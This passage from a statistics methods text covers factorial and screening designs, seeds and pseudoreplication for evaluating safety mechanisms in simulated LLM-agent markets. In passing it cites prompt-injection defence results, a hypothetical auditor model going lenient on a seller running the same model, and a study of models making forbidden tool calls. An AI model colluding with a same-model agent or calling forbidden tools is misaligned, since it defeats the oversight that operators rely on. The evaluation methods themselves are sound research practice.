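A factorial also estimates main effects more precisely than a one-at-a-time study of the same size, because every run contributes to every main effect. Let N be the total number of runs, k the number of mechanisms and σ the standard deviation between runs in a cell. In the factorial, half the runs have audits on and half have them off, so the variance of the estimated main effect (the square of its standard error) is

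σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N.

A one-at-a-time study has k + 1 arms, one for the baseline and one for each mechanism. Each arm gets N/(k + 1) runs, and the comparison of audits with the baseline uses only two of the arms:

σ²(k + 1)/N + σ²(k + 1)/N = 2(k + 1)σ²/N.

Dividing the second variance by the first gives (k + 1)/2. With three mechanisms the ratio is 2, so a one-at-a-time study needs twice as many runs as a full factorial for the same precision. Stat-Ease, which sells software for designing experiments, makes the same comparison, with 8 runs for the factorial and 16 for the one-at-a-time study. With seven mechanisms the ratio would be 4.

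In the invented market, 128 runs give 16 per cell, and the standard error of a main effect is √(4 × 36/128) ≈ 1.06 points. Varying one mechanism at a time, with 32 runs per arm, gives a standard error of √(8 × 36/128) = 1.5 points. Moving runs to the shared baseline reduces this only slightly, to about 1.45 with 47 baseline runs and 27 in each other arm. The factorial analysis has to include the other mechanisms in the regression, as above, or the differences they cause would count as noise.

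Each effect is estimated using the runs in all eight cells, so sixteen runs per cell are not necessarily too few. *Optimizing cognitive-behavioral therapy for social anxiety disorder*, the protocol of a trial with 16 combinations of treatment components, warns against treating such a design as a multi-arm trial, because the aim is not to compare the 16 conditions with one another. CADIO, a website on the design of behavioral interventions, likewise explains that power for a main effect depends on the number of participants at each level of a factor, not the number in each cell.

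The gain applies only to main effects. An estimate of the effect of audits with suspension and the reputation record both off, made without assumptions about interactions, can use only two cells of the factorial. Its standard error is √(2 × 36/16) ≈ 2.12 points, worse than the 1.5 of the one-at-a-time study. The interaction of audits and suspension also has a standard error of 2.12 points, twice that of a main effect, so estimating interactions as precisely as main effects requires more runs.

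Daniel, in a paper for the Third Berkeley Symposium, added that moving from one factor to a two-level factorial brings "a great gain in generality" at no loss of precision. An experimenter can use this to study features of the market as factors, such as a low and a high share of dishonest agents. The result then covers both kinds of market, and the interaction between audits and the share of dishonest agents shows whether audits work better in one of them. Factors can also have more than two levels. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) studied groups of LLM agents with a visible leader, a hidden coordinator or no leader, under two levels of alignment. Its main experiment had 25 runs in each of the six cells, so it could compare the alignment levels using 75 runs per level and any two forms of organisation using 50 runs per form.

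### How the analysis can change the answer

Many analysts code off and on as 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1. Both versions fit the overlapping market perfectly. With the reputation record off, they are:

harm = 14 − 2x_A − 2x_B + 2x_A·x_B (coded −1 and +1)

harm = 20 − 8a − 8b + 8ab (coded 0 and 1)

In the 0/1 version, the coefficient of a is the effect of audits when suspension is off (b = 0). It is −8, and mistaking it for the main effect would overstate that effect by a factor of two. In the −1/+1 version, doubling the coefficient of a gives the average effect. *Bahamas National Implementation Project*, a protocol for an HIV-prevention programme in schools, prefers −1/+1 coding because it matches the classic definitions and preserves power for interactions. The gain in power requires at least three factors, because with only two, both codings give an identical test of the interaction. With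 three, the 0/1 coefficient of ab describes the interaction when the reputation record is off and uses half the runs, so its standard error in the invented market is 3.0 points instead of 2.12.

Leaving interactions out of the regression has larger consequences. In the overlapping market, the 0/1 model without the ab term becomes

harm = 18 − 4a − 4b.

Dropping the interaction halves the coefficient for audits, although the data are the same. The model without the interaction also predicts harm rates of 18% with neither mechanism and 10% with both, when the true rates are 20% and 12%. With −1/+1 coding and equal numbers of runs per cell, dropping the interaction doesn't change the estimated main effects, but the predictions have the same errors.

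Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, examined 27 factorial experiments published in five leading economics journals between 2007 and 2017. Nineteen had been analysed without interactions. When Muralidharan and colleagues included the interactions, more than half of the results lost significance. This does not show that the treatments had no effect, because with interactions included, each treatment's coefficient under 0/1 coding measures the effect of that treatment alone and has a larger standard error because it draws on fewer observations. The original analyses gained their precision by assuming that the interactions were zero.

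A common compromise is to test the interaction and drop it if it is not significant. Kahan and colleagues advise against this because it can bias the result. Suppose that audits in the invented market prevent 5 harmful tasks per 100 when suspension is off and 1 when it is on, an interaction of +4 points. With 128 runs, the test would miss this interaction about half the time. The experimenter would then report the average effect, about −3 points (standard error 1.06), as the effect of audits alone, which is really −5 points. It is safer to decide before the first run which of the three comparisons is the main one, keep the interactions in the model, and report each comparison with its interval. Muralidharan and colleagues show that newer methods can recover some power without ignoring the interactions.

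### Interactions that exist on one scale only

Whether two mechanisms interact can depend on whether the experimenter measures effects in percentage points or as ratios. Suppose harm in the invented market is 20% with neither audits nor suspension, 10% with either one and 5% with both. Audits prevent 10 points of harm without suspension and 5 points with it, so the interaction is +5 points. But audits halve harm in both cases, so there is no interaction on a ratio scale. Logistic regression, which many analysts use to model whether a task is harmful, works with odds (the number of harmful tasks divided by the number of harmless ones). Audits multiply the odds of harm by 0.44 without suspension and by 0.47 with it, and only a very large experiment could detect the difference.

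The ratio describes how the mechanisms might work, with each stopping half of the harmful tasks that would otherwise occur, regardless of the other. But the operator's costs depend on the number of harmful tasks. If audits cost as much as 6 harmful tasks per 100, they are worth buying for an unprotected market but not for one that already has suspension. The main analysis should therefore use percentage points, and any claim about whether two mechanisms interact should name the scale.

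Some interactions exist on every scale. In the overlapping market, audits reduce harm when suspension is off and do nothing when it is on. Changing the scale cannot remove this interaction, because it does not change whether an effect is zero. The same is true if audits reduce harm in one setting and increase it in another. Rates of exactly zero are harder to interpret. Once confinement had reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 0%, the authority check had no attacks left to prevent, so those cases cannot show whether the two defences stop attacks in the same way or are each strong enough to stop all of them.

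It also matters how the factors are defined. *The marginality principle revisited* recounts an exchange in which the statistician Dennis Lindley pointed out that relabelling the factors can turn a main effect into an interaction, and John Nelder replied that such relabelling may make no practical sense. It sometimes does make sense in a simulation with LLM agents. Suppose harm rises only when the auditor and the seller run on the same language model, because the auditor is then lenient. If there are two models, an experimenter who uses the auditor's model and the seller's model as factors will find no main effects and a large interaction. An experimenter who uses the seller's model and "same model or different" will find a single main effect. The second result is easier to report, and it corresponds to a decision the operator can make.

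### When a factorial is the wrong design

Some combinations of mechanisms cannot exist. If the suspension rule acts only on audit findings, it never suspends anyone while audits are off, so the cell with suspension alone repeats the baseline. The experimenter should then run three cells (neither, audits, and audits with suspension) and define the effect of suspension only for markets with audits. A milder version of this problem arises when components share a part. Ho and colleagues tested a checking tool that a coding agent could call while it worked and a rule that ran the same check before the agent could finish. They acknowledge that their estimate for the tool partly mixes the effects of the two.

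A factorial is also wasteful if the operators will deploy either the whole package or nothing. With 128 runs, comparing 64 runs with all three mechanisms to 64 with none estimates the package's effect with a standard error of 1.06 points. The factorial has only 16 runs in each of those two cells, so its standard error is 2.12 points, and it would need four times as many runs to match the simple design. The simple design cannot show which mechanisms are unnecessary, but operators who would never split the package do not need that information.

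If the operators will adopt only one of several mechanisms, it is better to treat the mechanisms as levels of a single factor. This could apply to the five mechanisms in *GT-HarmBench*. A platform that wants only one of them can choose by comparing each with the baseline and with the others. Testing mechanisms one at a time is also better when the main aim is to learn what each does on its own and the experimenter is unwilling to assume that interactions are negligible.

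A full factorial can also have too many cells to run. *Design of experiments with multiple independent variables* (2009) recommends weighing what a design can reveal against the resources it takes, including the number of conditions. Adding a condition to a simulation may only require changing a setting, so factorials are easier to run there than in a clinic or a factory. But each added mechanism doubles the number of cells, and ten mechanisms make 1,024. An experimenter who cannot run every cell at least once has to run a carefully chosen fraction of them and accept that some effects will be impossible to separate.

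## Screening many mechanisms with few runs

A full factorial of ten on/off mechanisms has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells and yields 1,023 effects, including 10 main effects and 45 interactions between two mechanisms. The other 968 involve three or more mechanisms, and an operator would seldom act on them. Running every cell once would cost about $51,000 at $50 a run, the lower of the two prices in *FutureSim*. A screening design covers the same ten mechanisms in as few as 12 or 16 cells. It is meant to find the mechanisms with large effects so that a later experiment can study them properly, and it works only if most other effects are small.

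### Half of a factorial

Suppose the operators of the invented market consider a fourth mechanism, a warning in every agent's prompt (D). Testing all combinations of the four mechanisms would take 16 cells. To use only eight, the experimenter lists the eight combinations of A, B and C and sets D in each by the rule x_D = x_A·x_B·x_C, which statisticians call a generator and write as D = ABC. The warning is on whenever an odd number of the other three mechanisms is on.

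| Mechanisms on | x_A | x_B | x_C | x_D | x_A·x_B | x_C·x_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| A and D | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| B and D | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| A and B | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| C and D | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| A and C | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B and C | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| All four | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

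Each mechanism is on in four cells and off in the other four, and every other mechanism is on in half the cells of each group. Subtracting the mean of the "off" cells from the mean of the "on" cells estimates the mechanism's main effect, because the other main effects cancel out. These estimates are as precise as those from a full factorial with the same number of runs.

The last two columns are identical, so no analysis can separate the A–B interaction from the C–D interaction, and the data can only be used to estimate their sum. All such pairs follow from the generator, D = ABC. Multiplying any column by itself gives a column of +1s, written I, so multiplying both sides of the generator by D gives I = ABCD. Multiplying that by A gives A = BCD, and multiplying it by AB gives AB = CD. Woods and Lewis (2015), in *Design of Experiments for Screening*, list the complete set for this design: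 each main effect is aliased with the interaction of the other three factors, and the pair interactions are aliased two by two (AB with CD, AC with BD, AD with BC).

A fraction's resolution is the number of letters in the shortest product that equals I, which is four here. In a resolution III design, at least one main effect is aliased with a pair interaction. Resolution IV keeps main effects clear of pair interactions but leaves some pair interactions aliased with each other. Resolution V keeps main effects and pair interactions clear of one another. For ten mechanisms, the smallest standard fractions have 16 cells at resolution III, 32 at resolution IV and 128 at resolution V. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (Lejeune Herman, Strouwen and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory study that screened ten signalling proteins for growing blood stem cells in 16 runs. The study picked out four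 proteins, and follow-up experiments confirmed them.

These designs come from farms and factories, where each new combination takes work to set up. In a simulation, a new cell is often one more line in a settings file, and the money goes on the runs. With 128 runs for ten mechanisms in the invented market, main effects have a standard error of 1.06 points whether there are eight runs in each of 16 cells or one in each of 128. Using 128 cells also separates all 45 pair interactions and leaves 72 degrees of freedom for estimating the noise. So it is usually better to use as many different cells as the budget allows, and to keep the 16-cell design for budgets of a few dozen runs.

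### How a screen can hide a working mechanism

Suppose audits and the suspension rule overlap as in the factorial example, where either one alone cuts harm from 20% to 12% and both together do no better. Suppose also that the reputation record now lowers harm by 4 percentage points whatever else is on. To save runs, the experimenter tests the three mechanisms in four cells with the generator C = AB, so the record is on when audits and suspension are both on or both off.

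| Invented market, fraction C = AB | A | B | C | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C alone | off | off | on | 16% |
| A alone | on | off | off | 12% |
| B alone | off | on | off | 12% |
| A, B and C | on | on | on | 8% |

The estimated effect of the record is

(16 + 8)/2 − (12 + 12)/2 = 12 − 12 = 0 points.

This contrast measures the main effect of C plus half the A–B interaction. (Woods and Lewis include the half in their definition of an interaction.) The interaction is +8 points, so the contrast equals −4 + 4 = 0. The estimates for A and B are both −4, which is correct because their aliases, the B–C and A–C interactions, happen to be zero.

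The experimenter could not detect this error from the results, because three main effects and an overall average fit four cell means perfectly and leave no misfit to notice. More runs make the problem worse by narrowing the interval around the wrong estimate. With 32 runs in each cell, the 95% interval for C is about −2.1 to +2.1 points, which excludes every effect of 3 points or more. The experimenter could then report, with apparent rigor, that the record has no effect that matters, when it actually prevents 4 harmful tasks in every 100.

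Running the other four cells, where x_C = −x_A·x_B, exposes the error. Harm is 20% with nothing on, 8% with A and C, 8% with B and C, and 12% with A and B. The estimated effect of C is now

(8 + 8)/2 − (20 + 12)/2 = 8 − 16 = −8 points,

which is the main effect minus half the interaction. The average of the two estimates, 0 and −8, is −4, the true effect of C. Half of their difference is +4, which is half the interaction. With 32 runs in each of the eight cells, the interval for C runs from about −5.5 to −2.5 points. If a model provider changes its model between the two batches and shifts every harm rate by the same amount, the shift is aliased only with the three-way interaction, so these estimates survive it.

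The same aliasing can also make a factor with almost no main effect appear to have a large one. *PACE*, the factorial of three defences, ran all eight cells, and over those cells the main effect of the adaptation step is a 1-point reduction in attack success. Suppose a screen had run only the four cells in which adaptation is on exactly when confinement and the authority check are both on or both off. Attacks succeed 33.3% of the time with adaptation alone and never in the other three cells, so adaptation would appear to raise attack success by about 17 points. In a screen of the remaining four cells, it would appear to lower attack success by about 19 points.

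### Designs for longer lists

A 12-cell Plackett–Burman design can test up to 11 factors. The experimenter takes a published row of 11 signs, shifts it one place at a time to make 11 rows, and adds a row with every factor on. For any two factors, each of the four on/off combinations then occurs exactly three times, so main effects do not bias one another's estimates. Pair interactions are partially aliased with main effects, with one third of each interaction added to or subtracted from the estimated main effect of every other factor. In the invented market, the A–B interaction would shift the estimates for the other nine mechanisms by 1.3 points each, so C would appear as −2.7 or −5.3 instead of 0. This error is smaller, but with 11 factors, 45 interactions affect each main-effect estimate. Running a second set of 12 cells with every sign reversed removes the bias from all of these interactions.

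Definitive screening designs, which Bradley Jones and Christopher Nachtsheim introduced in 2011, are for factors with numerical settings, such as an audit rate of 0%, 25% or 50%. The runs come in mirror-image pairs. In each pair, one factor stays at its middle setting while the others take high or low settings, which are swapped in the second run. A final run puts every factor at its middle setting. Because of the mirroring, interactions between two factors don't bias the estimates of main effects. The middle settings reveal curvature, such as when raising the audit rate from 0% to 25% helps more than raising it from 25% to 50%. A mechanism that can only be on or off has no middle setting, so it needs a modified design.

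Group screening tests factors in bundles. In sequential bifurcation, the experimenter compares a cell with every factor off to a cell with every factor on. If harm differs, the experimenter runs a new cell with only the first half of the list on to find which half is responsible, and keeps splitting any half that still has an effect. When one factor out of 128 matters, this takes nine cells. The method requires every effect to have the same known direction, because a helpful and a harmful mechanism in one bundle could cancel. It can also miss mechanisms whose effects overlap. In the invented market, harm is 12% both with A alone on and with A and B on, so the experimenter would discard B, or A if B came first in the list.

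Morris's method of elementary effects changes one factor at a time from many random starting points. Woods and Lewis define the elementary effect of factor i at a starting point x as

EE_i(x) = [Y(x + Δe_i) − Y(x)]/Δ,

where Y is the outcome and Δe_i is a step of size Δ in factor i alone. For an on/off mechanism this is simply the change in harm on switching it on, given a random setting of the others. A path that changes each of ten factors once takes 11 runs, and ten paths take 110. A large average marks an important factor, and a large spread marks one whose effect depends on the rest. Audits in the overlapping market have elementary effects of −8 and 0 equally often, for an average of −4 and a spread of 4.

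The method suits simulations that give nearly the same answer every time, because each elementary effect is the difference between two single runs. In the invented market, random variation alone gives this difference a standard deviation of 6√2 ≈ 8.5 points, twice the spread that the overlap produces. After 110 runs, the average for one mechanism has a standard error of at least 2.7 points, compared with about 1.1 for a factorial design with the same number of runs.

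| Design | Cells for ten factors | Main assumption | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution IV fraction | 32 | Three-way interactions are negligible | On/off mechanisms that may overlap |
| Plackett–Burman | 12 | Pair interactions are small | A cheap first pass with expensive runs |
| Definitive screening | 21 | Few effects are active | Numerical settings |
| Sequential bifurcation | Up to 6 if one factor matters | Known directions, no overlap | Dozens or hundreds of factors |
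| Elementary effects | 110 with ten paths | Little random variation | Scripted simulations with unknown interactions |

### Separating effects from noise

A design with one run per cell may have as many effects to estimate as data points, which leaves no data for estimating the noise. Analysts therefore assume that most effects are close to zero and use the small estimates to gauge the noise. In a half-normal plot, they sort the estimates by absolute size and plot them against the sizes expected from pure noise. Inactive effects fall near a straight line through the origin, and active ones lie above it.

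Lenth's method turns the same idea into a calculation. A coding-agent experiment from June 2026 provides an example. Ho and colleagues tested four aids for an agent that writes input files for GEOS, a simulator of underground rock and fluids: document retrieval, a memory sheet, and a file check in two forms, as a tool the agent can call and as a stop rule applied before it finishes. They used the eight-cell fraction with D = ABC, which needs half the runs of the 16-cell factorial, and ran each cell three times. Scores range from 0 to 1, and the agent without aids scored 0.910. The reported main effects are −0.037 for retrieval, +0.011 for the checking tool, +0.008 for the memory sheet and −0.008 for the stop rule. The three contrasts for aliased pairs of interactions, calculated from the cell averages, are −0.010, +0.007 and +0.002.

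Lenth's calculation for these seven estimates goes as follows:

1. The median absolute estimate is 0.008. Multiplied by 1.5, it gives a first guess at the standard error, 0.012.
2. Estimates larger than 2.5 times this guess, or 0.031, are set aside as probably real. Only retrieval qualifies.
3. The median of the remaining six, again multiplied by 1.5, gives a standard error of 0.012.
4. A t-value with 7/3 degrees of freedom, 3.76, turns this into a margin of 0.045.

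The estimated effect of retrieval, −0.037, falls inside the margin, so by Lenth's method none of the seven effects is distinguishable from noise. But the method is known to be strict with so few estimates, and it isn't needed here because each cell has three runs. The standard deviations within cells imply a standard error of about 0.009 and a 95% interval for retrieval of roughly −0.056 to −0.017, so retrieval probably did lower scores on these tasks. Lenth's method should be used only when a screen has neither repeated runs nor enough degrees of freedom to estimate the noise directly.

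Ho and colleagues wanted to catch aids that work only in combination, but the fractional design only partly allows this. Their own example, the interaction between retrieval and the stop rule, is aliased with the interaction between the checking tool and the memory sheet. The shared contrast of −0.010 shows that the two interactions have a small sum, which could mean that both are small or that they are large and opposite in sign.

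### Are few effects large?

All these methods rely on regularities that statisticians have seen in past experiments. Sparsity means that only a few factors matter. Hierarchy means that main effects tend to be larger than interactions between two factors, which tend to be larger than interactions among three or more. Heredity, in its strong form, means that important interactions occur only between factors that both have large main effects.

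Li, Sudarsanam and Frey made the main attempt to measure these regularities, in a meta-analysis of 113 data sets from published factorial experiments. Li (2006), in *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application*, used Lenth's method to decide which effects were active. This is slightly circular, because the method assumes sparsity and is less likely to detect active effects when there are many of them. Woods and Lewis consider the evidence for hierarchy in physical experiments substantial, but they cite industrial experiments in which strong heredity fails. In such cases, a screen for main effects can miss factors that matter.

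Li's thesis also reports that most active pair interactions raised the outcome. They added to the increase when experimenters used main effects to raise the outcome, and generally worked against main effects used to lower it. This could be a problem for safety experiments, because safety mechanisms are meant to lower harm. If the pattern carries over from engineering, most of their interactions will be positive, like the one in the overlapping market that hid the effect of the reputation record.

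The way people build safety systems also gives reason to expect large interactions. Designers add layers so that one catches what another misses, and two layers that can each stop the same attack have a large interaction by design, as confinement and the authority check do in *PACE*. Sparsity is also doubtful, because a platform's shortlist of ten safeguards contains mechanisms that someone already expects to work, whereas a chemist may list 15 ingredients without knowing which ones matter. A screen of safety layers should therefore have at least resolution IV. If the budget allows only resolution III, the experimenter should choose generators that don't alias any main effect with the interaction between two mechanisms likely to stop the same harm.

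### Screens that adapt as results come in

A fixed design uses as many runs on unpromising factors as on promising ones. Han, Mylona and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments*, instead start with fewer runs than factors and drop factors round by round. In their illustration, with 80 factors of which five matter, a first round of 40 runs eliminated 64 factors, and two further rounds of 7 and 2 runs left exactly the right five. That example had only main effects. The default scoring fits a linear model and fails when interactions dominate, so the user then has to substitute another score. Elimination is also final, so a mechanism whose effect is hidden in the first round by overlap with other factors is not tested again.

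The July 2026 method of Lejeune Herman and colleagues chooses each run based on all earlier ones. They train a neural network on simulated experiments to pick the combination that will reveal most about which factors are active. After the last run, a statistical model that assumes sparsity and strong heredity gives each factor a probability of being active.

They tested it on simulated data modelled on published studies, scoring each method by F1, which combines the share of active factors found with the share of declared factors that are active (1 is perfect). With 15 factors and 8 runs, the adaptive method scored highest at 0.45, though its lead over the next best method could have been due to chance. From 10 runs on, it did no better than a fixed design optimised under the same model. At 16 runs, the adaptive method scored 0.78, the fixed design 0.80, and a classical Plackett–Burman design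 0.49, so most of the gain over the classical design came from the statistical model rather than from adapting. Adaptation helped more when factors outnumbered runs. With 26 factors and 16 runs, 30% of the factors the adaptive method declared active were inactive, against 38% for the fixed design.

The advantage disappeared when half or more of the factors were active, as they may well be on a shortlist of safeguards. The main tests also used simulated data that followed the heredity rule. Performance held up in a check that relaxed the rule, but that check included very few active interactions. For most safety experiments with ten mechanisms and a hundred runs, a resolution V fraction is a safer choice than either adaptive method and much easier to explain.

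### What a null in a screen permits

If a mechanism shows no visible effect in a screen, its effect is not among the largest, provided that nothing aliased with it has a large effect. This is enough to decide what to study next, but not to report that the mechanism does nothing. Woods and Lewis note that missing an active factor is often worse than keeping an inactive one, since nobody investigates a discarded factor further. Experimenters should therefore lean toward keeping mechanisms for further study.

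The follow-up depends on which effects are aliased. After a resolution III screen, repeating the design with every sign reversed separates all the main effects from pair interactions, as the second half did for the reputation record. After a resolution IV screen, the main effects are already separate from pair interactions, and a few cells from outside the fraction can separate the pairs aliased with each other. Ho and colleagues added one such cell, with every mechanism on except retrieval. The four main effects predict a score of 0.923 there, and the agent scored 0.911, which is well within the noise of three runs. To support a claim that a particular mechanism is useless, researchers should test it in a small full factorial with the mechanisms most likely to compensate for it, using enough runs to rule out the smallest effect that matters in each setting the operator might use.

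A null result may also hold only for the tasks in the screen, so dropping a mechanism because of it can discard one that helps elsewhere. The stop rule had a main effect of only −0.008 on the GEOS tasks, where the bare agent already scored 0.910 and had little room to improve. When Ho and colleagues ran the same eight cells on OpenFOAM, a simulator of fluid flow, the bare agent scored 0.681 on a different measure and the stop rule's main effect was +0.168, by far the largest of the four. Each OpenFOAM cell had only one run, but all four cells with the rule scored above 0.83 and all four without it scored below 0.70.

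## Seeds, runs and independent observations

The standard errors in the earlier examples are calculated from the scatter between runs and the number of runs. They are correct only if the runs are independent, which depends on what the seed controls.

### What a seed controls

In a scripted simulation the seed fixes every random draw, so a second run with the same seed and settings adds no information.

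With LLM agents, the seed usually controls only the code around the model. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) had 16 LLM agents send jobs to two simulated servers. The seed set the agents' internal identifiers and the lotteries that decided which requests an overloaded server accepted, but the models' replies were unseeded. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answer questions from notes they wrote themselves, and the seed determined the topic and the false answer planted in the notes. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) compared coding-agent runs, and in most of them the seed was only a label that no code read. A report should therefore list the random draws that its seed controls.

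Results can vary with both the simulator's seed and the model's own sampling. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, separated the two by running a robot-control model three times on each seed of a deterministic simulator. On 39% to 60% of seeds, depending on the task, some runs succeeded and others failed. When Sheng and colleagues also seeded the model's sampling, all three runs had the same outcome on each of 100 seeds in one task.

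Repeating a seed with LLM agents thus gives a new observation of the models' behavior in the same simulated world. This adds some information, but usually less than a run with a new seed.

### Why temperature zero does not help much

Rounding differences still make runs diverge at temperature zero, though somewhat later than at higher temperatures. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) compared runs of coding agents token by token. With DeepSWE-preview, the median first difference came at token 5 at temperature 1 and at token 56 at temperature zero. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero matched for 93 tokens, after which one began to "search" for a piece of code and the other to "check" the source. The first run looked in a single file and patched the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

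Temperature zero can also change how well an agent performs. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at zero, so an experimenter who chose zero for repeatability would be studying a weaker agent whose runs still varied. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that model-serving systems have begun to adopt code that keeps the order of addition constant. However, exact repetition is mainly useful for finding bugs.

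### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models, each in two agent programs and at two temperatures. They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on the same 500 programming tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. An improvement of 2 or 3 points between two single runs may therefore be noise. The standard deviation, which was 0.7 to 1.8 points, is more useful for planning because the gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of runs.

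These standard deviations are smaller than independent coin tosses would give. One configuration solved 34.4% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If every task had a 34.4% chance of success, the standard deviation would be √(0.344 × 0.656/500), or about 2.1 points. The difference is probably because every run uses the same 500 tasks, and the agent nearly always solves some and nearly always fails others. The agent also attempts each task separately, so a failure on one cannot affect the next. In a simulated market, one failure can cause others, which makes results vary more between runs than they would if tasks were independent.

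### Why tasks in one run are not independent

Tasks in the same run share a population of agents. If the randomly drawn population is unusually dishonest, harm is more likely in all 100 tasks. Agents also react to one another. One fraud may make its victim warier or teach other agents that fraud works, and a reputation record makes it visible to all of them.

Agents can make the same choices even when they cannot communicate. In a control experiment with no server failure, Ezaki and colleagues showed agents running on GPT-6-luna how many requests each server had received, accepted and rejected in the previous round. In all 12 groups, all 16 agents first chose the larger server, which had room for six. The ten rejected agents then all switched to the smaller server, which had room for two, and the eight rejected there all went back to the larger one. The experiment produced one pattern 12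 times, so counting its 192 agents as 192 observations would greatly exaggerate the evidence. Ezaki and colleagues therefore used the group as their unit of analysis.

Statisticians call it pseudoreplication when a study counts repeated measurements of one experimental unit as independent observations. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) illustrates this with a network simulation in which a million data packets come from one run, making them a million observations of a single unit. The paper's rule is to count observations at the level where the experiment draws new conditions. For a simulated market, that level is the run. The run remains the unit even if only half the agents in it receive a warning, because the warned agents change what the others encounter.

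### The design effect

In the invented market, a task ends in harm with probability 0.2, so the variance of its outcome is v = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the m = 100 tasks in a run were independent, the run's harm rate would have variance v/m = 0.0016, a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, but the observed standard deviation is 6 points.

Suppose that any two tasks in the same run have correlation ρ. The number of harmful tasks then has variance mv + m(m − 1)ρv, where the second term comes from the pairs of tasks. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the harm rate:

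variance of a run's harm rate = (v/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which dependence multiplies the variance. In the invented market it is 6²/4² = 2.25, so

ρ = (2.25 − 1)/99 ≈ 0.013.

A correlation this small would be invisible in a plot of the tasks, but its effect adds up over the 4,950 pairs that 100 tasks form. Each run therefore carries about as much information as 100/2.25 ≈ 44 independent tasks.

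Longer runs may not make each run's average more precise. If the correlation comes from something that lasts for the whole run, such as the honesty of the population, it links distant tasks as strongly as neighbouring ones. The standard deviation of a run's average then can't fall below √(ρv), or about 4.5 points, however long the run. If the correlation is weaker between tasks further apart in time, long runs do average it out. A pilot with a few runs of different lengths can help distinguish the two cases.

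### How counting tasks creates false positives

Suppose the experimenter compares five runs with audits and five without, but treats the 500 tasks in each group as independent observations. The standard error then appears to be √(2 × 0.16/500), or about 2.5 percentage points, when it is really 3.8. If harm falls from 20% to 15%, the p-value is about 0.04 with tasks as the observations and 0.22 with runs.

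If audits have no effect, the task-level test gives a false positive about 19% of the time instead of 5%. More runs don't change this rate, because the calculated and true standard errors shrink by the same factor. Longer runs can raise it. With 1,000 tasks per run and the same correlation between all pairs of tasks, the design effect is 13.6 and the false positive rate is about 60%.

Repeated runs of the same prompt raise a similar problem. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested whether six models would make forbidden tool calls under three system prompts, which gives 18 comparisons between prompts. They ran every configuration three times and pooled the runs, for about 252 observations per model and prompt. They acknowledged that runs of the same scenario resemble one another and that their test therefore understates the standard errors. Sixteen of the 18 comparisons were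 significant after a correction for the number of tests. When they kept one randomly chosen run per configuration, which left about 84 observations per model and prompt, 13 of the 16 remained significant across 100 random selections.

The three effects that did not survive the check were the smallest. They may still be real, since the check also discarded two thirds of the data. Some dependence remains as well, because the 84 observations come from 42 scenarios in two wordings each, and the scenarios fall into six domains that differed widely in difficulty. Averaging all the runs of a scenario, then comparing the prompts scenario by scenario, would have kept all the data and accounted for the repetition. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) takes this approach, averaging the two or three generations from each prompt before any test.

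### Common random numbers

Dependence can also work in the experimenter's favour. If both arms use the same seeds, an unusually dishonest population appears once with audits and once without, and subtracting one harm rate from the other removes much of its influence. This technique is called common random numbers. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs, n the number of seeds and r the correlation between the two runs that share a seed. Then

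variance of the estimated difference = 2σ²(1 − r)/n.

With five seeds in the invented market and r = 0.75, pairing reduces the standard error from 3.8 to 1.9 points. Without pairing, that reduction would take four times as many runs. If r = 0, pairing does not change the standard error. Pairing also has a small disadvantage, because the analysis estimates the noise from five differences instead of ten separate runs. The 95% interval then extends 2.78 standard errors to each side instead of 2.31, so with five pairs r must exceed about 0.3 before pairing narrows it. With 12 pairs, r must exceed only about 0.1.

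Sharing a seed does not guarantee a high r. Many simulations draw all their random numbers in order from one generator, and *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) explains how an intervention can then change which number each decision gets. Suppose that in the invented market the program uses the fifth number to decide which agents meet. With audits on, it uses the fifth number to pick a task to inspect and the sixth to decide the meeting. Every later draw also shifts by one place, so the two runs have little in common after that point except the seed.

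Giving each process its own random number generator fixes this problem. Audits then draw from one stream and meetings from another, so switching audits on doesn't change the random numbers used for meetings. A stream can still become misaligned between conditions if the suspension rule removes an agent, because the program then draws fewer meetings. A more robust method is to compute each random number from the seed and a description of the event, such as "agent 4 meets agent 9 in round 12". Ezaki and colleagues generated some of their agents' private numbers this way, from the seed and the agent's identifier, so each agent had the same number in every condition.

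The gain can be large when the draws stay aligned. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) tested an alignment method on three health models. For some applications, the method reduced the number of simulations needed to reach a given standard error by a factor of more than ten, which corresponds to an r above 0.9.

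### Pairing when the model's replies are random

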